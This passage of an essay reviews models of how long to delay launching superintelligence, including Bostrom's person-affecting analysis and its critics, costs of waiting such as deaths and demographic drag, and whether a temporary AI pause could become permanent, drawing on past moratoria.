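A delay that led to deaths or lower output could still be worthwhile if it made AI safer. Several philosophers and economists have modeled this choice. In most of their models, the risk of catastrophe falls while people wait, but each year of waiting brings some loss. They disagree about what that loss is.

### The simplest rule

Suppose that superintelligence would either kill everyone or bring an enormous benefit, and that someone can choose when to launch it. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe at launch. Safety research lowers this risk at a rate *s* per year. Each year of waiting destroys a fraction *m* of the benefit, for example because that share of the people who would have enjoyed it die first.

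One more year of waiting then has two effects:

1. It raises the chance of a good outcome by about *s* · *p*.
2. It loses a fraction *m* of a benefit that would have come with probability 1 − *p*, which costs *m* · (1 − *p*).

Waiting makes sense as long as the first number is larger. The two are equal, and it is time to launch, when the risk has fallen to

*p** = *m*/(*m* + *s*).

If the risk starts at *p*₀, getting there takes ln(*p*₀/*p**)/*s* years.

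If people have 40 years left to live on average, and the same chance of dying every year, *m* is 1/40, or 2.5%. With *s* at 10%, the threshold is 20%:

| Risk at launch | Gain from another year | Cost of another year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 1.25 points | Wait |
| 20% | 2 points | 2 points | Either |
| 10% | 1 point | 2.25 points | Launch |

Starting from a 50% risk, the wait is about nine years, and about a fifth of the people alive at the start die during it. Someone alive at the start still has a 64% chance of living to enjoy the benefit, compared with 50% under an immediate launch.

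The rule permits a 20% chance of killing everyone, which is still a terrible risk, because another year of waiting would, on these numbers, lose more than it gained. For the same reason, very slow safety progress favors launching sooner. If *s* were only 1%, the threshold would be 71%, and someone facing a 50% risk would launch at once. If *s* were 50%, the threshold would be about 5%, but the risk would fall to that level in less than five years.

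### Bostrom's risky surgery

Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence has the most detailed model of this kind. He takes the person-affecting view, so the harm of waiting is that people alive today die before AI can save them. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people live another 40 years on average. With it, they have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which gives them about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

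(1 − *p*) · 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the same comparison gives a highest acceptable risk of 44%.

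When Bostrom adds the option of waiting, he gets a slightly more exact version of the simple rule. These are some of the waiting times he calculates, by the risk at the start and how fast safety research reduces it:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
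| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The 31.4 corrects a misprint that a reader found.) Most of the waits are under ten years. Long waits occur only when the risk is very high and safety research is slow but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

Bostrom then changes what people value. In the case with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the centuries that AI might add count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, the wait drops to 6.7 years. Finally, he adds risk aversion by making each extra year worth somewhat less than the one before, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. That raises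 the wait to 8.4 years.

These changes are modest, and Bostrom concludes that the overall pattern is robust. That is true when safety research makes steady progress, but the best launch date is much less stable when progress is slow. For example, if a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, the 3% discount rate alone changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years.

### When to take the pause

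In the model so far, Bostrom assumes that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety research always moves at the same speed. He drops both assumptions in a later version, which has two phases. The first lasts until developers can deploy the AI, and the second is a deliberate pause before they do.

He expects safety research to speed up at the start of the second phase, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. In his scenario, progress is very fast for weeks or months, then fast for about another year. It returns to its earlier speed for several years before becoming very slow. The best pause usually lasts a few months or a few years and comes at the end.

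Sometimes it is even worth hurrying through the first phase to reach the point where safety research is most productive. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Hurrying makes sense only if developers then stop, and competition could make that hard. Bostrom acknowledges that whoever leads the race today is only a few months ahead.

He also models safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The developer then launches within a year or two if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing, rather than choosing a date in advance. This is closer to how a sensible company would behave, although the tests in the model can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

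In the model, the best launch date is earlier for people who are old, sick or poor than for someone young and comfortable, because they have less to lose if AI goes wrong and less time to wait for it to become safer.

Bostrom doesn't present any of this as a case against every pause or as a policy recommendation. But he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, it could come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered, or it could push AI development into secret military programs.

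The basic model overstates the harm of waiting because it assumes that 2.5% of people die every year from the start. The actual figure is about 0.8%, since some 63 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. The 2.5% rate fits the average person's remaining life of about 40 years, but most of the deaths come late in that period. With *m* at 0.8%, the simple rule gives a threshold of 7% and a wait of 19 years instead of nine. On Bostrom's other assumptions, the true answer is somewhere in between, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

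### What the critics say

Olle Häggström admires Bostrom's earlier work but found the paper shocking. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper leaves out future generations, whom Bostrom had spent much of his career defending. He thinks Bostrom can't escape responsibility by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies.

Häggström also thinks the model misdescribes people alive today. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

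Bostrom also posted the paper on LessWrong, where commenters made similar points. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as their children's happiness and the world's survival. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, said that the paper's ethical assumption determines its answer. He argued that if only people alive now matter, and only AI can make them nearly immortal, then of course humanity should gamble almost everything on AI.

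Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view isn't his overall position, but that it might be one part of a more complicated view and so is worth studying separately. He also argued that governments in practice care much more about current citizens than about people who might exist in the distant future. He thinks older people's wish to protect children is a reason to launch later, but children's own wish to save their parents and grandparents is a reason to launch earlier.

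Another participant in the thread defended Bostrom's approach by citing falling birth rates, arguing that people would have more children if they cared strongly about posterity. This is weak evidence, because many people have fewer children than they say they want, and someone without children can still be appalled by human extinction.

One reader based an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk in his model could also mean the share of humanity that dies at launch. The launch-or-never calculation would then favor launching even if it were certain to kill 97% of people, so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. The reader added that Bostrom's gamble with extinction is even worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

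Bostrom answered that the 97% is a threshold for when launching raises life expectancy, not for when the risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more of what matters. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that many people dislike outcomes in which a few win everything.

The reply addresses the 97% figure but not the underlying problem, since, as the reader pointed out, the later models only change the number. Under the simple rule with a 20% threshold, killing a fifth of humanity to give everyone else a vastly longer life would be as acceptable as taking a 20% risk of extinction. Someone who rejects the killing has to explain why taking the risk is any better.

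The same reader reran Bostrom's basic model to see how much the answer changes if people care a little about future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, a purely selfish person would wait eight months and could expect to live another 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of those years to protect future generations would wait 11 years. The risk would then be about 6%, compared with 19% after eight months, and this person would still expect to live for a thousand years. If people were willing to give up half their expected years, every wait in Bostrom's basic table would be at least 28 years.

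Bostrom's case for short delays depends on people giving no weight to posterity, and even a modest concern for it is enough to lengthen the delay from months to a decade. This is probably the most useful criticism, because it doesn't require anyone to abandon the person-affecting view entirely.

Other readers questioned whether superintelligence was the only way to live longer. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing bodies for later revival, would make longer waits worthwhile. In his paper's example, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they might reasonably put off superintelligence for 50 years, since most of them would still be alive to benefit. A pause that left medical AI alone would therefore do less harm than one that also stopped medical AI.

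### What else makes waiting costly?

Deaths during a delay matter much less on an impersonal view, but the chance that something else destroys humanity first is still a reason not to wait forever. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) assumes that humanity faces a constant yearly chance of extinction from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and that a safe superintelligence would end those dangers.

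The simple rule applies again, but *m* is now the yearly chance of extinction. Binder's example sets this at 0.1% and safety progress at 10% a year, which puts the threshold at about 1%. If the risk from AI starts at 50%, the rule implies that humanity should wait 39 years for it to fall to that level.

This differs from Bostrom's nine years only because of *m*. In Bostrom's model, the harm from waiting comes from deaths that wouldn't threaten the species, and it is 25 times as large as the harm in Binder's model, which comes from the chance of extinction.

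Binder also points out that governments and companies care about their own survival, and so may accept more risk than humanity should. As a result, sharing a safety technique could raise the danger. For example, a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of being wiped out in a war would accept an AI risk of up to 9%. It would wait if the risk were 12%, but launch if a new safety technique cut the risk to 8%, which is still eight times the level that humanity as a whole should accept.

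*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives a more general argument for speed. If humanity is passing through a dangerous stage of technology and will be safe afterward, faster progress means less time in danger. Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year until some future invention ends it. Delaying that invention by five years then adds about half a percentage point to the chance of extinction. If technology never makes the world safe, a catastrophe eventually happens however fast progress is.

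In this model, stopping forever at a dangerous level of technology also ends in catastrophe. That gives the population argument some support, because a world that reached Jones's ceiling on technology might be stuck at such a level. But a temporary pause doesn't cause permanent stagnation.

The general argument doesn't fit an AI pause well, because it concerns speeding up all technology together. A pause would slow one technology while others, such as vaccines, continued to improve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that slowing a dangerous technology while supporting protective ones may reduce risk more than changing the overall speed. In one of their examples, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up everything else makes long-run survival impossible when it would otherwise have been possible.

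The models also include risks that come from inventing a technology rather than from living with it afterward. If launching superintelligence carries a one-time risk of this kind, delaying the launch reduces that risk only if someone uses the time to make the system safer.

Charles Jones, the economist who also modeled the ceiling on technology, treats lost income as the main cost of caution. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

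The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their well-being, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being instead levels off toward an upper limit, along a curve that many economists consider realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 4%.

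A second model has a single risk at the moment people adopt AI. It gives the highest acceptable risk for different benefits, using the same curve:

| What AI brings | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 4.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years | 29% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies only slightly more extinction risk than fast growth does, because people who are already rich gain little from more money. Longer lives justify much more risk. Jones explains that a fall in the ordinary death rate and a risk of extinction are measured in the same units, since both change a person's chance of being alive.

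Jones also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the death of 10% of the population. He writes that many people feel extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risks. Bostrom's reader found the same problem.

Jones's model doesn't include the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. He suggests that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further, and then to use calculations like his. His work is therefore about whether to launch AI at a given level of risk, while the simple rule is about when to launch it.

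The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes two further losses from delay, the services customers go without and the lead a developer gives up to a rival. Gan imagines a regulator who promises to limit the monthly risk of losing control of AI. The regulator also promises that no new capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because by then a rival might have caught up.

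In Gan's scenario, a lab working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. The lab could instead spend the first year using all its computing power for safety research. Its supply of chips grows during that year, so the same 18 months of development then takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the lab can use the rest for more safety research.

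That would cut the risk to 8%, even if safety research were barely productive enough for the plan to work. Customers would get nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would otherwise have received over five years. With more productive safety research, seven and a half months of preparation would be enough, and the loss would be about 4%. The scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk rather than measurements, and few companies could survive two years without customers. But it shows how much a single year could achieve if a lab spent it almost entirely on safety.

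### Adding population decline to the rule

Population decline barely features in these models, even though several of them are about the costs of delay:

| Model | What makes waiting costly | Role of population decline |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | People alive now die before AI can help them | None |
| Binder | Something else might destroy humanity first | None |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Humanity spends longer at a dangerous level of technology | None, since they take the pace of technology as given |
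| Jones | People miss out on growth and longer lives | Changes how much the future counts |
| Gan | Customers lose services and a rival catches up | None |

In Jones's model, a shrinking population has the same effect as caring less about the future, because fewer people will be there to enjoy it. That makes extinction a smaller loss, so the model accepts a higher risk of it. With unlimited consumption, lowering population growth by one percentage point raises the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 8.6%.

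Jones's other work implies that a shrinking population would also slow growth, and this matters more. If living standards would never rise again without AI, the acceptable risk doubles to about 14%. But that figure is for a choice between AI now and no AI ever, so it doesn't mean a country should accept a 14% risk to avoid waiting five years.

To find out what population decline adds to the cost of a delay, we can put it into the simple rule. The demographic drag over 50 years was 4.5% of technology, or roughly 0.1% a year. If that were the only cost of waiting, *m* would be 0.1%. The next table compares this with other costs, always for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year:

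| Cost of waiting | *m* | Launch when risk reaches | Length of wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| Deaths, at today's actual rate | 0.8% | 7% | 19 years |
| Demographic drag | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |

The numbers in the bottom row are the same as in Binder's example, although the loss from waiting is of a completely different kind. Someone whose *only* reason to hurry was the loss of researchers should be willing to wait decades.

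Most people who oppose a delay have other reasons too, and the drag adds little to them. Raising *m* from 2.5% to 2.6% moves the threshold from 20% to 20.6% and shortens a nine-year wait by less than four months. Even these figures overstate the effect, because the drag is far below 0.1% a year at first.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the 39-year figure in particular shouldn't be taken literally. The rule treats a 1% loss of technology as a 1% loss of everything AI would bring, and it assumes the drag is the same every year.

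The rule depends above all on the assumption that safety research keeps cutting the risk by the same proportion for four decades. If researchers ran out of useful ideas after ten years, the risk would be stuck at 18%. Waiting longer would then do a little harm and no good, so the best time to launch under the rule would be after ten years, not 39. Someone at that point might prefer to look for a completely different way to build AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares would, but the rule doesn't include that option.

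Population decline would matter much more if AI ended the decline and if people who are never born count as a loss. Under those assumptions, if the population halved every 60 years, *m* would be about 1.2%, the threshold 11% and the wait 15 years, though the world's population won't be falling that fast for decades.

### How much risk would a delay remove?

The most important number in these models is *s*, the rate at which waiting makes AI safer. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Modelers therefore have to guess *s*, and their models show only what would follow if the guess were right.

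These models are more useful for working out how much a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile than for calculating exactly how long to wait. Their waiting times range from nothing to centuries depending on the inputs. In the forum discussion *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing AI?*, one participant thought that an economic model's simplifications canceled out its gain in rigor, at least for decisions people have to make now. That criticism is fair when applied to the exact waiting times.

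The next table does this for a five-year delay. It shows how many percentage points the delay would have to take off the risk of catastrophe, if the risk starts at 50% or at 15%:

| Cost of the delay | Cut needed from 50% | Cut needed from 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, at Bostrom's rate | 6.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Deaths, at today's actual rate | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Demographic drag | 0.06 points | 0.09 points |

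The first two rows assume that superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, so they put the loss from a five-year delay near its maximum under the person-affecting view. The cut in risk needed to justify the delay is smaller when the risk starts high, because many people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

A delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points would pass every test in the table except the one with Bostrom's death rate and a starting risk of 15%, where it would fall just short. The demographic loss is so small that cutting the risk by a tenth of a point would offset it. Population decline therefore gives almost no reason to change their mind to someone who thinks a five-year delay would reduce the risk by several points. Anyone who thinks the delay would achieve nothing already has a reason to oppose it.

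People who have thought about the question for years disagree about how much a delay would reduce the risk from AI. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce it substantially, though they wouldn't rely on that. Lifland expects that getting the risk very low would take many years. Someone who thinks that current methods are safe, or that researchers learn about safety mainly by building stronger models, would expect a delay to help much less.

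The benefit of a pause also depends on how people use it. In Gan's scenario, a year makes a huge difference because the lab redirects nearly all its computing power to safety. A pause in which companies moved their researchers to new products would achieve far less. Proposals also differ on when to pause. Bostrom would wait until researchers can study the dangerous system, while Scher and colleagues would stop before anyone builds it.

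## Could a short delay become a permanent one?

All these calculations assume we know how long a delay will last. A government that announces a three-year pause can't guarantee it will end after three years, because other people may be in charge by then. Anyone who worries about population decline can therefore accept that three years hardly matter and still oppose the pause because it might last a hundred. This is the best reply to the mismatch argument, and it works even if a very long pause is unlikely.

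### How a temporary ban could harden

Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban". Governments might also keep extending a pause without deciding to make it permanent.

One reason they might do so is that people dread an immediate harm much more than a distant one. Bostrom compares this to someone who has resolved to go swimming but balks at the cold water. This could delay AI forever. Suppose people count the danger of launching superintelligence as 10 points of harm, whenever the launch happens, and each year of waiting as 1 point. If they weigh all years equally, launching now adds up to 10 points and launching next year to 11, so they launch now. If they give everything after this year half weight, launching now is still 10 points, but waiting a year seems to be only 1 + 5 = 6. They wait, intending to launch next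 year, but when next year comes they do the same sum and wait again.

A pause could also drag on even if everyone's preferences are consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group may prefer to wait a few decades for safer AI, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced it. An aging electorate might push for a shorter delay, since in Bostrom's model older people have more reason to hurry. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and worries more about a single dominant country or an international body that could choose the timing freely.

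A long pause may also become harder to end. If chips and algorithms keep improving while training is on hold, AI could advance suddenly once the pause is over. Officials who fear that jump have a reason to extend the pause, which would make the jump bigger. The companies that would lobby for a restart may also have moved into other businesses by then.

A delay could also become permanent if the conditions for restarting are too hard to meet. If a law required companies to prove that a new system was safe, they might never be able to, because nobody knows how to prove this about a system capable of hiding its intentions. Some supporters of a pause also want to be able to extend it. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) prefers a plan that includes the option to "fortify" a global pause so that it can last indefinitely.

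### Would the investment come back?

Even if a pause ended on schedule, AI development might not resume at its old speed. wolajacy argues that only two basic forces drive AI progress, the falling cost of computing and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, so it would be hard to revive after a pause, and progress would then depend on cheaper computing alone.

Progress could resume after a pause if computing keeps getting cheaper. The price of computing has halved roughly every two or three years since the 1940s. Suppose that after a pause, investors will pay for only a hundredth of the computing that the next big training run needs. If the price halves every two and a half years, the same budget will cover the run after about 17 years.

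Better algorithms would shorten the wait. If they also cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the run would become affordable in a little over three years. At half that factor, 1.5 a year, the wait would be just under seven years. A slump of this kind could turn a short pause into a delay of a decade or two, but it would be unlikely to stop AI forever. The wait would be longer if chip makers also cut back, as they might without the AI boom to pay for new factories.

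AI funding fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again around 1990, and recovered both times. But those slumps involved far less money, and investors today might be warier of an industry that governments had already shut down once. However, companies that kept selling their existing models during the pause would still have customers and income when it ended.

### Why a very long pause would be hard to maintain

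Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks there is little risk that people would stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She finds the worry about AI so strange that she wonders whether she is missing something.

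She also thinks people who worry about this trust the present generation too much and later ones too little. A society that pauses AI in 2027 can leave decisions about 2050 to the people living then.

This argument is persuasive about forgetting, but people can remember a technology and still not use it. Germany, for example, has closed its nuclear power plants, though people there still know about the technology. Grace's claim is also only about extremely long pauses. A pause that ended after twenty years would be consistent with it, but many people who are old today would have died by then.

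In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a different reason to doubt that a pause could last. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and he supports preparing ways to slow AI down. He points out that governments can restrict access to chips much more easily than they can stop people from inventing better algorithms. As algorithms improve, any chips that governments failed to restrict become more useful for building powerful AI.

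Suppose a secret project has 1% of the computing power it would need to build a dangerous system today, and never gets any more. The time until it can build the system depends on how quickly algorithms improve:

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Time until 1% is enough |
|---|---|
| By a factor of 3 | 4 years |
| By a factor of 1.5 | 11 years |
| By a factor of 1.1 | 48 years |

For the pause to hold for a century, the yearly factor would have to stay below 1.05. Governments would have to nearly stop research on algorithms for several generations, which would be extremely difficult even with a research ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

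This makes a permanent pause less likely, but it should not reassure people who want a pause for safety. A pause that collapses because somebody cheats leaves the cheater in the lead, which is probably worse than a planned restart. The risk of cheating also gives governments determined to prevent it a reason to build a very intrusive surveillance system. If they succeeded, the pause could last much longer than Carlsmith's argument suggests.

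### What happened after earlier moratoria

Scientists and governments have paused dangerous technologies before, with very different results:

| What stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Some gene-splicing experiments | July 1974 | Scientists agreed to resume most of them in February 1975 |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research | October 2014 | The government resumed funding in December 2017, with new reviews |
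| Germany's oldest reactors | March 2011, for three months | Parliament voted that June to abandon nuclear power |
| Approval of new Swiss reactors | 1990, for ten years | The moratorium expired, but voters approved a new ban in 2017 |
| American, British and Soviet nuclear tests | November 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 |

The gene-splicing pause is the most encouraging case. In a letter, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. At that meeting, held at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed on safety precautions, and most of the work went ahead. By 1978, researchers had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria.

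So a pause can end quickly without ruining a field, at least when the people who start it also arrange how to end it. But this pause was voluntary, covered only some experiments and involved a fairly small group of scientists who wanted to get back to work. An AI pause would probably involve governments, huge companies and an anxious public. The accidents those scientists feared never happened, which made it easier to relax the rules later, whereas AI researchers might find more to worry about the longer they look.

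Gain-of-function research can make a virus more dangerous or better at spreading, usually so that scientists can prepare for natural outbreaks. The 2014 pause covered work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and was to last until officials adopted a new policy, which took more than three years. An apparently modest condition can therefore take years to meet, even when nobody is trying to ban the research forever. Any comparison with a pause on the whole AI industry is loose, because the 2014 pause stopped only federal funding and officials exempted some projects. In 2025, an executive order again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, so lifting the first pause didn't settle whether the government should fund it.

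In Germany, a temporary shutdown of nuclear reactors became permanent. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered the country's seven oldest reactors offline for three months. They never restarted, and Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023.

The three-month pause was only one cause of Germany's nuclear phase-out. Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima. The accident revived an old plan that many voters had always supported. This suggests that a temporary pause on AI is more likely to become permanent in a country where many people wanted a permanent one from the start. Bostrom similarly expects a pause that grows out of a mass movement against AI to be harder to end than one that officials adopt for practical reasons.

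In Switzerland, by contrast, the ten-year moratorium on approving new reactors ended on time, and in 2003 voters refused to renew it. But the end of the legal ban wasn't enough to restart construction. No company had started building a reactor by the time of the Fukushima accident, after which the country turned against nuclear power again.

The United States had no national ban on new reactors, yet utilities ordered none for about thirty years after 1978. Costs had risen, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had frightened the public. When a company later built two reactors in Georgia, they opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. This fits wolajacy's fear that a stalled industry is hard to revive. It also shows that a valuable technology can stall for decades without a pause, so a pause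 would not necessarily be the cause of a long delay that followed it.

Germany, however, could replace its reactors with wind, gas, coal and imported electricity. If advanced AI can do what its supporters hope, a country that gives it up will have no comparable substitute and will face much stronger pressure to restart. AI is also easier to copy than a reactor.

None of these national bans stopped nuclear power worldwide. China built dozens of reactors while Germany was closing its own. A ban on frontier AI would have to be global to stop it permanently, and there is no good precedent for such a ban.

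The halt to nuclear testing comes closest, because it involved rival powers, but it lasted less than three years. France never joined, and it tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union then resumed testing, and the United States followed. In 1963, those two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the air, under water and in space, but they went on testing underground. This supports Carlsmith's doubts about how long rivals can hold back together, although the treaty's ban has lasted, which shows that they sometimes can when a ban is narrow and cheating is easy to detect.

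### How a small chance changes the expected cost

These cases are too few and too different from AI to give a probability that a pause would get stuck. But the arithmetic shows why even a low probability matters. Suppose a government plans a three-year pause, and there is a 95% chance that it ends on time and a 5% chance that it lasts a hundred years. Its expected length is

0.95 · 3 + 0.05 · 100 = 7.85 years,

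or about 7.9. Almost two-thirds of that comes from the unlikely case.

The effect on the demographic drag is even larger, because the drag grows faster than the length of the pause. With the same values in Jones's equation as before, and researchers already declining by 1% a year, a three-year pause costs about 0.04% of technology and a hundred-year pause about 10.2%. The expected loss is therefore

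0.95 · 0.04% + 0.05 · 10.2% ≈ 0.55%.

That is about 13 times the loss from a pause certain to last three years, and more than 90% of it comes from the 5% chance. It is also more than twice the loss from a pause certain to last 7.85 years, the expected length (0.24%). Calculating from the expected length therefore understates the demographic loss when a pause could become very long.

| Chance that the pause lasts 100 years | Expected length | Expected demographic drag |
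|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 years | 0.04% |
| 1% | 4.0 years | 0.14% |
| 5% | 7.9 years | 0.55% |
| 10% | 12.7 years | 1.1% |
| 20% | 22.4 years | 2.1% |

A one-in-250 chance that the pause becomes permanent is enough to double the drag. If the number of researchers holds steady until 2056 and then starts to fall, a three-year pause beginning in 2027 causes no drag unless it becomes permanent. A 5% chance of that happening accounts for the entire expected loss of about 0.27%.

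The mismatch argument is therefore incomplete, because anyone who says that population decline hardly matters during a three-year pause also has to explain why the pause would end. But the expected loss is still small. Under the simple rule from the models of waiting, if the risk of catastrophe starts at 50%, cutting it by about 0.3 percentage points would make up for a 0.55% loss.

The other losses from a very long pause are much larger. Almost everyone alive today would be dead in a hundred years, so on the person-affecting view, a 5% chance of such a pause removes about 5% of the expected benefit of AI to them. To make up for that, the pause would have to cut a 50% risk by about 2.5 percentage points more than the planned three years required. This loss comes from ordinary deaths, so it would be nearly the same if birth rates were at replacement.

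On the impersonal view, a century's delay matters little, but a permanent ban could be an existential catastrophe if humanity needs superintelligence to achieve most of its potential. wolajacy goes further and considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk. But Grace thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. They disagree partly about how likely a pause is to last forever, since someone who shared wolajacy's view of a permanent ban could still support a pause that was almost certain to end.

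The 5% is only an illustration. If a pause came up for renewal every three years, with the same chance of renewal each time, a 5% chance of lasting a century would require about a 91% chance at each renewal and imply an average length of 34 years. With a 50% chance at each renewal, the pause would last six years on average and have only about a 1 in 500 chance of lasting thirty.

A pause that will very probably end after three years therefore has a real chance of lasting a hundred only if some event makes it much harder to end once it has survived its first few years. For example, the government might write the ban into a treaty that is hard to leave, or the industry might collapse. People who fear a permanent pause should explain what that event would be, and people who design pauses should try to prevent it.

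### Designing a pause that ends

The most important choice is whether the pause ends or continues by default when legislators can't agree. If the law has an expiry date, the pause ends unless its supporters win a new vote. Otherwise, its opponents must win a vote to end it. Legislatures often fail to agree, so this default could matter more than the law's official purpose. Requiring a larger majority for each extension would make endless renewal harder still.

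Restart conditions help if someone can check whether developers have met them. It is easier to check whether an AI has passed particular tests than whether there is proof of safety or scientific consensus. Bostrom likes the idea of allowing advanced AI once it meets safety standards, but warns that sensible standards could be hard to write precisely enough.

Someone also needs the authority to approve the restart. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which lets it continue once it is safe enough. Green-lighting is harder to arrange between countries, because inspectors may need to see secret algorithms to judge a system. Because a halt is easier to arrange, countries may agree on that first and leave the rest for later. They could then be able to stop AI effectively without having an accepted way to restart it.

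Some pauses would end by themselves. One example is Irving's pause, which a company drops if its rivals don't join in. The company would still have most of its staff when it restarted. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it ends when a competitor catches up. He also suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centers were idle. Either of the pauses Bostrom describes is much less likely to become permanent than a worldwide ban with no end date.

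If such features cut the chance of a hundred-year pause from 5% to 1%, the expected length would fall from 7.9 years to 4.0 and the expected demographic drag from 0.55% to 0.14%, with no change to the planned length.

But features that make a pause easier to end also make it easier to end too soon. If alignment researchers needed five years and the pause was set for three, a divided legislature could let it lapse while AI was still dangerous. Scher and colleagues prefer a long halt because of this risk. A compromise would be a fixed term that legislators could vote to extend only if AI systems were still failing tests chosen before the pause began.

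## Could population decline close the window for building advanced AI?

A pause in AI development could end on schedule but too late, if the world's population had by then become too small to finish building advanced AI. Robin Hanson warns of this deadline because he expects population decline to nearly halt innovation for centuries.

In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's model, but that each discovery also speeds up innovation by making the world richer and better informed. Growth has been roughly exponential for a long time, so he infers that the two effects roughly cancel. A growing economy then finds a similar number of innovations every year, each worth a similar percentage gain to some industry. In a shrinking economy, discoveries still get harder, but there are fewer resources for making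 them.

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson estimates how much innovation the world can still expect.

### How Hanson gets his number

He assumes that innovation is proportional to what the world economy produces, and that the economy doubles every *D* years until it peaks, then halves every *H* years. He asks how many more years of ordinary growth would produce as much innovation as the entire decline.

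1. If the economy produces *Y* a year at its peak, the decline produces *Y* · *H*/ln 2 in total, even if it goes on forever.
2. An economy that kept growing for another *T* years would produce *Y* · (*D*/ln 2) · (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1).
3. Setting the two equal gives 2^(*T*/*D*) = 1 + *H*/*D*, and therefore

*T* = *D* · log₂(1 + *H*/*D*).

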